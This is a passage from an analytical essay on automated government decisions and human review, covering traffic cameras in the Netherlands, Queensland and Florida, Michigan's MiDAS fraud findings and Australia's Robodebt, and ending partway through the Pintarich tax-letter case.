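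Bovens and Zouridis argue, however, that automation moves discretion to the people who design the system. Programmers, lawyers and policy staff have to define vague terms and decide how one process connects to another. The designers of the student grant system had to translate the rules on travel expenses into code, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone the rule applies to, rather than only the people whose files one official handles.

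They also feared that the result would be too rigid. Under the old system, the prosecutor might lower the fine if a driver could prove that a speed-limit sign had been missing. In 2002, they wrote that the law no longer allowed this. The rules now seem less strict, since de Wilde and Nauta report that courts regularly reduce fines on appeal for special circumstances, sometimes personal ones. Discretion over speeding fines has thus moved partly to the system's designers, who make choices for all drivers in advance, and partly to the judges who hear the few cases that reach court.

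For this reason, Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to be able to check how agencies translate laws into software, and citizens to be able to inspect the decision rules online. They also proposed hardship clauses that would let people whose circumstances don't fit the software ask a member of staff to look at their case.

Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the middle stage, screen-level bureaucracy, may be the worst of the three arrangements. By the early 1980s, the officials who awarded student grants were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on software that supports legal decisions, which found that most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

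### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how much freedom a designer has even with a simple rule. They used a sensor to record a car's speed during an hour-long commute, then asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would compare the speed with the limit and issue mock tickets. Hartzog and Conti presented the work at Stanford Law School in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

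*Strict-ish liability?*, an article on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that for the same drive and the same limits, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor took one reading a second and the car was speeding for ten minutes in total, the strictest program would issue 600 tickets and the most lenient none. A program that treated each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence might issue five or six.

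The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many, and whether its length made it more serious. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin. On hilly roads, the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly to the limit, so a program without a margin would punish a driver who had tried to comply.

These programmers had no legal training and no instructions on what to count, which a real agency would give. A fixed camera also measures speed at one place, which avoids most of the difficulty about continuous speeding, though somebody still has to choose the margin. The experiment is still good evidence that the text of a speed limit doesn't determine how many fines a drive deserves.

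The researchers concluded that discretion after the event may be important even for the simplest offences. Their results support at least as well the more modest conclusion that the rule needs to be more precise. A legislature could publicly decide that one stretch of speeding is one offence and that the first few kilometres an hour over the limit don't count. Every program would then have to follow the same rule, and no officer would need to look at each drive. An officer would still be useful for circumstances that the rule omits, such as a missing sign, but the 52 programmers weren't disagreeing about those.

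### Deciding what a photograph shows

A phone offence is harder to automate because no instrument measures whether a driver is holding a phone. Somebody has to look at a photograph and interpret a hand, the angle of the head and perhaps the corner of a dark object. The Dutch police use a camera system called MONOcam to detect these offences and require human approval before any fine goes out. *Values?* (2024), an ethnography of the system, draws on more than 120 hours of observation with 10 of the 11 police teams that used it.

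An officer sets up the camera on a motorway bridge and sits in a van with a laptop. The software finds the windscreen and number plate of each passing car, reads the plate and looks for a phone in the driver's hand. It lists possible offences and deletes the other photographs. For each case on the list, the officer must decide whether the photograph shows an offence and whether the software has read the plate correctly. A second officer checks every case the first accepts. If both agree, the first officer completes a largely pre-written report and sends it to the collection agency, which issues the fine.

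MONOcam is efficient. In one session, a single officer using it found 14 offenders. That same day, 22 officers stopping cars in the traditional way caught 29, about 1.3 each.

The officers made their own judgments about what the software flagged. Almost all of them used some version of the motto "when in doubt, throw it out". In one case, an experienced officer thought the driver's posture and gaze were enough for a fine, but the officers deleted the photograph after a newer colleague pointed out that less than a full finger was visible.

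However, officers differed a good deal in what they counted as doubt, so whether a driver got a fine could depend on which officer was in the van. Some were very strict, while others accepted photographs in which the supposed phone could just as easily have been a pen. A manual built into the software gave criteria, such as how many sections of a finger should be visible, but these left room for interpretation. Only one person in each team had received formal training, and the others learned from that person.

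The MONOcam officers had a different kind of discretion from a patrol officer before 1990. They could interpret a photograph generously, but they couldn't change the amount of the fine or hear the driver's explanation before deciding. *Values?* treats their judgments as evidence that much discretion survives automation, contrary to what Bovens and Zouridis expected. Much discretion does survive in judging what happened, but much less in deciding what the driver deserves.

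Officers paid less attention to the number plates. One officer, noticing a plate that the software had misread, said that he usually checked all the plates before closing the program, then realised that he hadn't checked any of the others that day. When he did, they were all correct. "That really makes you lazy", he said, and joked that the camera's occasional mistakes were useful because they kept him alert. He was thus sceptical of the software where it often erred but inattentive where it seldom did. This inattention would make a rare misreading dangerous, since the fine would go to a stranger.

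A second officer should help, but how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each officer alone would reject 80 per cent of the software's wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, the second will catch 80 per cent of what the first misses, and together they will catch 96 per cent. If both find the same photographs misleading, they may catch little more than 80 per cent. The second officer also knows that a colleague has already accepted the case, which could make a repeated mistake more likely. The study includes no measured catch rate, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

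Human involvement also had effects the designers hadn't planned. The software once flagged a driver who was holding up both middle fingers. The officer saw that there was no phone, but he looked up the number plate anyway, found that the car had no insurance and prepared a fine for that instead. A reviewer with access to other databases can dismiss a false alarm, but can also use it to find a different offence.

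Because the planned online portal wasn't ready, how drivers could see the evidence also depended on which officer they reached. One officer arranged for a driver to view the photograph at a police station in another province. Another told drivers to lodge a formal objection, although he worried that the procedure could take a year and that some people would run up surcharges while they waited.

In response to these findings, the police opened the online portal in March 2023, reminded officers of the criteria and the importance of the second check, and began planning regular meetings for key users. Photographs of drivers the software hasn't flagged now stay on screen for only three seconds, because some officers had been photographing the screen for amusement.

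### When the reviewer sees too little

Dutch parking enforcement is a less encouraging case. At least 40 municipalities use scan cars, which photograph number plates as they drive through the streets, and software checks whether each parked car has a permit or has paid. A person, usually in an office, reviews every suspected violation before the fine goes out. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), estimates that more than 10 per cent of the three to five million fines a year are wrong, which would be at least 300,000 fines that had passed human review.

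The main problem seems to be that a reviewer in an office sees only the images and the software's result, while an officer on foot could look through the windscreen for a disabled person's parking card. The authority found that holders of these cards often run into problems with the system. Only a few municipalities still send someone to check on the spot.

Municipalities often point to the accuracy of the number-plate reader, which is generally high. The authority recommends that they consider the false discovery rate instead, which is the share of issued fines that are wrong. The two measures can differ widely because only about one scan in 75 leads to a fine. If 75,000 scans produce 1,000 fines and 100 of those are wrong, a town can truthfully say that more than 99.8 per cent of its scans caused no wrongful fine, even though one fine in ten was a mistake.

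With scan cars, a driver may also collect several parking fines before the first letter arrives, whereas a ticket under the windscreen wiper allowed the driver to correct the mistake the same day. An objection doesn't suspend the duty to pay. An automatic speeding fine may well be more reliable than these parking fines, because the rule depends almost entirely on speed, which the camera measures directly.

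### What each stage in Queensland decides

The first section used Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras as an example of screening out. The number of cases dropped at each stage is the difference between successive figures in the Queensland Audit Office's data for 2024.

| Stage | Received | Passed on | Dropped | Who looked at the dropped cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | About 205.7 million | Nobody, apart from any that an audit sampled |
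| Company staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | About 2.56 million | A company employee |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | About 23,000 | Two officials |

If the software were wrong about one in 10,000 of the assessments it dropped, it would miss more than 20,000 offences a year, equal to about 18 per cent of the fines. The transport department's weekly audits can find missed offences only if auditors also sample the photographs the software rejected.

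The company's employees handle about 7,400 cases a day, deciding whether a flagged photograph could show an offence. The system crops the images first to protect privacy. This is sensible, since a private employee has no need to see a passenger's face, but cropping also removes context, as the scan cars do. Florida's courts disagreed over whether a city could let a contractor screen red-light camera images at all.

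Only the revenue office decides whether to fine someone. Its two reviewers dropped about one in six of the cases that had already passed both the software and a company employee, so they were probably not just rubber-stamping. However, the office may have dropped some cases for reasons unrelated to the photograph, and the 114,000 fines include some that it later withdrew.

The process is demanding when a driver is fined, since at least three people look at the case. The Queensland Audit Office still criticised the transport department for never fully assessing the system's ethical risks, and listed inadequate human involvement among the risks to consider. It noted that the department had introduced the cameras before the state required such an assessment, but recommended doing one now.

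### A hand beside a head

In November 2023, a Dutchman named Tim Hanssen received a €380 fine, plus €9 in costs, for holding a phone while driving on the A2 motorway. He looked up the photograph and said he had only been scratching his head. Hanssen, who works with software that analyses images, published an explanation of how a system like MONOcam could mistake an empty hand for one holding a phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* collects his account and the press coverage.

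Under the MONOcam procedure, two officers should have accepted the photograph before Hanssen was fined. One report in the AI Incident Database says it is baffling that the person who checked the image didn't notice the error either. The oversight is easier to understand if the photograph was ambiguous to people in the same way as to the software. Human review protects best against errors that people easily recognise, such as software mistaking a windscreen wiper for a phone. A hand raised beside an ear is much harder to judge correctly, because people also infer a phone from that posture.

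The database entry records no ruling on an appeal, so the claim that the fine was wrong rests on Hanssen's account and the photograph. Many outlets nevertheless reported the error as fact and attributed it to the camera. The Jerusalem Post, for example, ran the headline *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving*. The coverage blamed the software and hardly mentioned the officers, although the fine legally required their approval. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would instead suggest that the officers would be blamed for approving it.

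### Appeals with and without a suggested outcome

Software can also be used in appeals, where a person is supposed to correct earlier mistakes. For *Justitia ex machina* (2024), Kolkman, Bex and colleagues helped develop an AI system for traffic-fine appeals at a Dutch court and studied its use through interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users. They compared decisions by the system alone, by legal experts using it and by legal experts without it, and found that using the system affected the experts' decisions. They concluded that such systems work best as support for legal decisions, and that the way the court handles these cases may reduce some of the risks.

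The finding bears on any claim that a tool which "only advises" leaves the decision unchanged, but it doesn't show that the advice made decisions worse. An expert might change her mind because the system found a relevant precedent she had missed, or because she trusted its suggestion more than the case file. To tell these apart, researchers would need an independent judgment of how each appeal should have ended, and lawyers may reasonably disagree about that.

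One of the researchers, Manuella van der Put, is a senior judge who designed and tested a system for these appeals in her doctoral research. According to Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022), the system extracted the facts from a file, checked whether the appeal was on time and whether the driver had paid the security, and found similar cases. It then suggested the most common outcome among them. This saved time and gave users a broader view of earlier rulings, but the system couldn't independently weigh the relevant law or decide how the law classified the facts. The court had not put it into use when van der Put defended her thesis in May 2022.

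Software is well suited to checking whether an appeal met its deadline. Using it to suggest the most common outcome to a judge needs more care, because a driver with unusual circumstances appeals to get a different outcome. The system that fined her ignored those circumstances, and the judge may be the first person with the power to consider them. If the judge starts from what usually happens to similar drivers, she is again treated as a typical case unless she can show that hers is different.

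## Florida's red-light cameras: whether an officer's click is a decision

Between 2014 and 2018, Florida's courts disagreed about whether an officer who clicks "accept" on a red-light camera case is deciding to charge someone or only confirming a choice that a private company has already made. The Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act, a 2010 state law, lets cities use the cameras but lets only officers issue citations. It also states that it doesn't prohibit "a review of information" by a city's agent beforehand. Much of the dispute was about how much that sentence allowed an agent to do.

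### From the camera to the citation

Judge Logue (2016), in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, describes how the process worked in Aventura, a city in Miami-Dade County. The camera photographed a car approaching the junction and again inside it, and recorded a twelve-second video. Employees of American Traffic Solutions (ATS), the company that ran the cameras, checked that the number plate was legible, looked up the car's registered owner and compared the images with the city's written guidelines. They then put the case into one of two databases. The police reviewed only the "working" database for possible citations.

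An officer logs in, looks at the photographs and video, and clicks "accept" if they show a violation. The click puts the officer's electronic signature and badge number on a notice, which ATS's system prints and mails. If the owner doesn't pay, submit an affidavit or ask for a hearing within 60 days, the system issues a formal citation and sends a copy to the court, without an officer looking again.

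People, not software, thus did the first sorting, but they had little freedom. The main guideline told them to pass on a case if the car's front tyres were still behind the painted stop line when the light was red. Software could apply the same rule, and the officer would still review only the cases that an earlier stage had passed on. One difference is that people can interpret a rule sensibly. The guidelines in another city, Oldsmar, listed police, fire and ambulance as emergency vehicles, and an ATS manager testified that she would include a sheriff's car. A simple program would include it only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

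### Hollywood, Aventura and Oldsmar

The city of Hollywood issued Eric Arem a citation in 2011. The Fourth District Court of Appeal first ruled against him, then reheard the case and dismissed the citation in October 2014, according to Local 10's *Ruling puts brakes on red-light cameras in most Fla. cities*. The court reasoned that only officers may determine whom to prosecute, but ATS, the city's contractor, chose which cases they saw and produced the citations. It said the officer "merely acquiesces" in the company's decision, and concluded that Hollywood had unlawfully delegated its police power.

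Two judges in Broward County then threw out 24,000 tickets (ABA Journal, *Two Florida judges dismiss 24,000 red-light camera tickets in one county*). A district court's ruling binds trial courts throughout Florida unless another district court disagrees, so trial judges also dismissed citations against Luis Torres Jimenez in Aventura and Tammy Vo Trinh in Oldsmar, although the judge in Trinh's case thought the Arem ruling was wrong. Both cities appealed and won in 2016.

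In Jimenez's case, Logue held that a city may use a contractor if the city keeps the essential decisions or sets standards that deny the contractor unrestricted discretion. He thought that seeing whether a tyre has reached a painted line takes no discretion. ATS taught its staff "when in doubt, send it out", so close calls went to the police. Only an officer could find probable cause, or enough evidence to reasonably believe that a violation occurred. Logue accepted that the Arem ruling was right on its own facts. Hollywood's contract had let ATS judge whether the images were good enough to prove a violation, and the ruling didn't discuss any guidelines from the city.

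Judge Wallace (2016), in *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*, reached the same result but thought the Arem court had been wrong. He pointed out that it had apparently heard no testimony from ATS about how the sorting worked, and that "merely acquiesces" looked more like a characterisation than a finding of fact. His reading is more convincing, because the trial judge in Arem's case had asked the appeal court about an officer who pressed "Accept" after viewing the image. The objection therefore can't have been that the officer clicked without looking.

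Both courts that ruled in 2016 also rejected the idea that an officer must personally produce and send the paperwork. Logue observed that this requirement would have officers sealing envelopes and sticking on stamps.

The reasoning of the 2016 courts would apply at least as well to a program that followed the same guidelines. It would apply less easily to an image-recognition model trained on past cases, because nobody at the city would have written the criteria the model used. A court could ask how often the model was right, but it would have no written rules showing that nothing was left to the contractor's judgment.

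### What the 2018 ruling settled

Jimenez took his case to the state's highest court. Justice Pariente (2018), in *Luis Torres Jimenez vs. State of Florida*, noted that Jimenez didn't dispute committing the violation. He had also dropped the argument that the city had unlawfully delegated its police power. He argued instead that "review" in the 2010 law meant only checking that images were complete and usable, and that Aventura's guidelines broke the rule that traffic law must be uniform across the state.

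The Florida Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that an agent may review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination". The agent can therefore screen out images that don't meet a city's written guidelines, but an officer must decide whether there is probable cause and whether to issue a citation.

The court was interpreting a statute. It didn't settle the general argument about delegated authority, or what a city could do if the legislature hadn't permitted review by an agent. It disapproved the Arem ruling only "to the extent it is inconsistent" with its own.

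All seven justices in *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State of Florida, etc* agreed on the result, but only three fully signed the main opinion. Justice Canady and the two justices who joined his separate opinion thought the details of a city's arrangement with its contractor weren't the critical issue, as long as only officers issued citations. On that view, written guidelines might not be necessary.

### Who decided what in Aventura

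Each month, ATS passed on about 5,000 images and screened out about 3,000. Officers approved 65 to 70 per cent of the images they reviewed. If those rates held for all 5,000, the monthly results were as follows.

| Outcome | Images a month | Share of all images | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 3,000 | 37.5% | ATS staff, under the city's guidelines |
| Passed on, then rejected | 1,500–1,750 | 19–22% | An officer |
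| Passed on, then approved | 3,250–3,500 | 41–44% | An officer |

Officers made every decision to send a notice, but ATS staff made about two-thirds of the decisions not to send one. The Arem court was right that the company strongly influenced who might face a charge. It doesn't follow that the company decided to charge anyone, because officers rejected about a third of the cases it sent them.

The city also made decisions in advance when it adopted the guidelines, usually by picking from options that ATS suggested. The law excuses a driver who turns right on red "in a careful and prudent manner" where such turns are allowed. Applying that phrase takes judgment, but Aventura set a speed threshold, telling ATS staff to forward right turns in which the car didn't stop and was going faster than 15 miles an hour. Evans (2016), a reporter, wrote that Logue pressed the city's attorney at oral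 argument about a driver who turned at ten miles an hour and whom ATS put "in the non-prosecute box". But his opinion treats the threshold as an instruction from the city that ATS merely carried out.

Aventura's test later looked stricter. In the Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles' *Red Light Camera Individual Jurisdictions’ Survey Responses*, the city says it asks whether the driver was careful and prudent and whether the car was going faster than 5 miles an hour. It sent 72,473 notices in the year to June 2024, and 45,337 of them (63 per cent) were for right turns. The driver going ten miles an hour, whom ATS would once have screened out, could now receive a notice, although the wording of the law has not changed. Bal Harbour says in the same survey that it asks whether the car slowed down and yielded to pedestrians. The choice of threshold may affect more drivers than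 anything an officer does with an individual video.

### What a rejection rate can show

Both courts that ruled in 2016 cited the officers' rejections as evidence of real review. In Oldsmar, officers found no probable cause in about half of the cases passed to them. Judge Wells, writing separately in Jimenez's case, said Aventura's rejection rate was reason enough to reject the claim that ATS was in practice choosing whom to prosecute.

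The rate shows that officers did not accept everything. It is a much weaker guide to how many mistakes they caught, partly because it depends on which cases ATS sent them. ATS deliberately sent doubtful cases, and Aventura's guidelines also required it to send every case involving a police, fire or other emergency vehicle. Officers would presumably reject many of those without much thought.

Suppose officers approve 3,400 of the 5,000 images they receive, an agreement rate of 68 per cent. If ATS stopped screening and sent all 8,000 images, and officers rejected the extra 3,000, the rate would fall to 42.5 per cent. If ATS instead became very good at predicting which images officers would approve and sent only 3,434, including the same 3,400, the rate would rise to 99 per cent. The same drivers would receive notices in all three cases, and the officers could be equally careful in each.

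A rate of 99 per cent would still be a reason to check on the officers. With only 34 images to reject in a month, they might stop looking closely, like the Dutch officer who forgot to check number plates because the software rarely misread them. The city could have a second officer judge a sample of cases without knowing the first officer's decisions.

Arem's judges would probably have seen a 99 per cent acceptance rate as confirmation that officers merely acquiesce. But their main objection didn't depend on the rate, since ATS would choose what officers saw whether they accepted 99 per cent of it or 65 per cent. Wells would have lost the evidence she relied on most, but Logue would still have had the contract, the guidelines and the testimony of Jeanette Castro, the officer who approved Jimenez's citation. Castro explained that the light had been red for 5.7 seconds, that the junction prohibited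 turns on red and that oncoming traffic was moving. Her testimony shows that she could give reasons for her decision, though she gave them in a case she knew was under challenge.

The 2018 ruling sets no maximum agreement rate. But an officer who clicked through cases without looking would hardly be determining probable cause, so the ruling leaves room to challenge such a click. It would be difficult for an individual driver to prove that the officer hadn't looked. In a case before the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida, a driver named Facella had tried to question an officer about seeing only the videos that ATS sent. The hearing officer let him ask questions, but not about the guidelines, and the notice stood.

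Successful challenges don't measure the officers' errors either, because people who contest a notice probably have better grounds than those who just pay. According to the state highway safety department's *Red Light Camera Report for Fiscal Year 2023-2024*, cities sent more than a million notices, of which about one in 190 led to a decided challenge. Of the 5,316 decided challenges, 1,204, or 23 per cent, ended in dismissal.

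### Errors for and against the driver

Part of Jimenez's complaint about uniformity was that ATS might have screened out other drivers, letting them escape citations. Wells compared this to a speeding driver who complains that the police didn't ticket everyone else who was speeding, and the Florida Supreme Court adopted her reasoning. It is a good answer to Jimenez, because a mistake that lets one driver off doesn't make another driver's citation wrong.

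Screening out also needs supervision, but errors in a driver's favour call for different safeguards from errors against her. A driver who receives a wrong notice knows about it and has a reason to object. She needs to see the evidence and reach a person who can cancel the notice, and a careful officer may prevent it from going out at all. A driver whom ATS wrongly screens out never hears about the case and wouldn't complain if she did, so a right of appeal can't correct the error. Somebody has to check the rejected images to find it.

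Both cities had some way to check the cases ATS rejected. In Aventura, ATS recorded a reason for each image it screened out, and a police sergeant periodically reviewed those reports. Oldsmar's officers could open the rejected cases, and ATS audited each employee's work thirty times a week. These audits are useful, but the company is checking its own staff. A city would learn more by having its officers regularly judge a random sample of rejected cases.

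Missed violations also have victims. According to a legislative report on the 2010 law, drivers who ran red lights killed 76 people in Florida in 2008. Selective leniency can also be unfair. If contractor staff dropped cases from one neighbourhood but not another, the drivers who received notices could reasonably object even if they were all guilty. The Florida Supreme Court pointed out that Jimenez hadn't suggested any such discrimination. Reviewing a sample of the rejected cases could also help reveal it.

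Screening out helps a driver only when it removes the whole case. The Arem court also worried that the contractor controlled what information officers received. Removing part of the evidence from a case that goes forward can hurt the driver. A video might show a flagman waving a car through a red light, while the two still photographs show only the car and the light. Officers in Aventura and Oldsmar received both the video and the photographs, so the danger was small there. It would be greater if a tool sent the officer only the picture that best supported a citation.

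### What the officer can't see

By law, Florida's red-light cameras record only the rear of a car, so even the most careful officer can't tell from the images who was driving. The state therefore sends the notice to the registered owner, who must pay or show that someone else is responsible.

In March 2026, a Broward County judge ruled that this shift in the burden of proof was unconstitutional and threw out a ticket, according to News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026). WFTV reported that the judge called the cases "quasi-criminal" and required the government to prove the driver's identity beyond a reasonable doubt. Unlike the objection in Arem's case, this objection would remain even if officers reviewed every image themselves. In June 2026, Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously to extend the county's camera contract for ten years,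 according to Lindsay's *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years* (2026).

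## Welfare fraud findings made with and without staff: Michigan and Australia

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud by people who had received unemployment benefits. In many cases the software made the finding alone, and in others staff took part. The state later reviewed both groups of cases, so we can compare them in a way the camera cases don't allow.

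### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the process worked.

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and flagged any mismatch. Staff could also open a case, for example after an employer objected to a claim.
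2. The software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she dealt with the agency online and 14 if she used paper.
3. If she didn't answer in time, the agency's rules required a finding that she had intentionally lied or concealed information. If she did answer, certain options led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone.
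4. The software sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the software demanded payment with interest and then had her tax refunds intercepted. If that wasn't enough, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to establish what anyone intended. It relied heavily on people's failure to answer questionnaires, and they had ordinary reasons not to answer. The agency sent some questionnaires to old addresses and posted others to online accounts that people had little reason to open once their benefits had ended. The form also didn't warn them that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

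Some of the mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so when the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of her claim.

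One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice listing wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency was prepared to treat these identical weekly figures as evidence of fraud, and it demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Her case doesn't show that the finding was false, because she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

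### What the state's review found

In January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the software alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent. By May, the state had also reviewed 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

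The final totals appeared that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Stage of the review | Software alone: overturned | Staff involved: overturned |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 93% of 22,427 | Not yet reported |
| May 2017 | No new figure | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| August 2017 (final) | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

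The Associated Press (2017) reported when the review ended that the state had reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings overall, or 70 per cent. The review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The well-known figure of 93 per cent therefore describes an early batch of automatic findings. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies that figure to more than 60,000 findings, for which it is too high.

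Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some findings were therefore reversed because they were unproven, and might have been correct.

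### What the gap can show

The error rate was half as high when staff were involved, but staff may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned to staff at random, and those that reached an investigator may have had better evidence from the start.

The review also covered only findings of fraud. Its figures leave out cases in which an investigator cleared a flagged claimant, so the share of the software's errors that investigators caught can't be calculated from them. Suppose 100 flagged cases went to investigators and 85 were wrong, the same share as among the automatic findings. If the investigators accepted all 15 correct flags and about 12 wrong ones, 44 per cent of their findings would be wrong, and they would have caught about 86 per cent of the software's errors. But if only 44 of the 100 flags were wrong, investigators who approved every flag would also have 44 per cent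 of their findings wrong, and they would have caught none of the errors.

"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. MiDAS recorded who had moved a case from one stage to the next, listing "batch" when the software had done so. In Kristen Mendyk's file, an employee opened the cases, and the software then moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings. The agency seems to have changed how it counted cases. In May it reported about 28,000 with some level of staff involvement, but in August it counted 22,589 that the software had referred to an investigator.

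Even when employees made the finding, they applied the same rules as the software. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in Michelle Davison's file. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and found fraud when she didn't reply. Because employees had to treat silence as fraud, they could do no more for her than MiDAS could. She won a late appeal in 2017.

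Of the findings with staff involvement that reviewers had overturned by May 2017, 72 per cent had relied on averaged wages. An employee who accepts the averaged figure makes the same mistake as the software. In another 15 per cent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which the original staff might also have learned if they had contacted her. The 44 per cent reversal rate is therefore more informative than the gap between the two groups. Even with staff involved, the agency used the same rules and data and made nearly 10,000 fraud findings that it later withdrew.

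CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend a result, which an examiner would then review. However, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. Examiners would therefore have had good reason to agree with the software.

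### After the software stopped deciding

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A spokesman quoted in Michigan Public's *State review* said trained staff now investigated every case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The legislature then prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. A federal settlement made the new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

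The US Department of Labor also banned wage averaging, and the Michigan legislature cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to an amount equal to it. If findings became more accurate, the ban on averaging and the telephone calls to claimants may have contributed more than the requirement that a person decide.

In the year to September 2016, after the automatic findings had ended, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because it covers appeals of every kind, not just fraud, and claimants often brought facts to the hearing that the agency hadn't seen.

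### Notice, hearings and damages

In *Cahoo*, the companies that had helped the state build and manage MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases, so automation couldn't have injured those people. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan replied that this missed the point, because employees and software had both applied rules that compelled a finding of fraud. It added that even if employees had taken every step, the claimants could still complain of inadequate notice. The court was deciding only whether the claimants could sue, not the merits of their claims.

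In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted two agency supervisors immunity from the claims of the four remaining claimants. In 2019, taking the claimants' allegations as true, the same court had accepted that the state cut off benefits without notice or a hearing, and that this would violate clearly established rights whether a computer or a person did it. By 2023, the evidence showed that these four had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings. The agency had sent them questionnaires and notices, and had collected nothing until months or years later. The court held that the forms didn't violate any clearly established law the supervisors should have known about, and left open whether the forms were constitutional.

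Claimants did better in the state courts. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but it took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 the agency declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four to three that people can claim damages from the state for this kind of violation of Michigan's constitution, if they prove what they allege.

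The State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement three months later. A court approved it in January 2024, giving about 3,000 people a total of $20 million, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The group was small partly because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015.

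The courts decided these cases on questions of notice, hearings and damages, and none held that the constitution requires a person to make the finding. Federal unemployment regulations come closer to requiring this, because under them a civil servant must establish the facts and determine eligibility.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake nationwide, but it averaged income over a year instead of a quarter, which hides even more variation. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, it spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would seem to have hidden income the whole time she was unemployed.

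Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't respond, the agency could treat the average as their real income and demand repayment. The result was usually a debt, rather than the finding of dishonesty that MiDAS made when people didn't respond.

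A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average doesn't establish. The Commission also found that government lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme began.

An official who divided the annual income by 26 on paper would have raised the same invalid debt. The earlier human checks were valuable because staff obtained evidence that the tax records didn't contain. If the agency had kept the staff but stopped them from requesting payroll records, the checks would have lost most of their value.

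### A tax letter that nobody had decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that a tax officer sent without reading. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he had asked the office to waive. In December 2014 the officer typed some details into a template, and a computer generated the letter in a deputy commissioner's name. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge".

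Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter by mistake and would waive only a small part of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the office had already decided the matter and couldn't decide it again.

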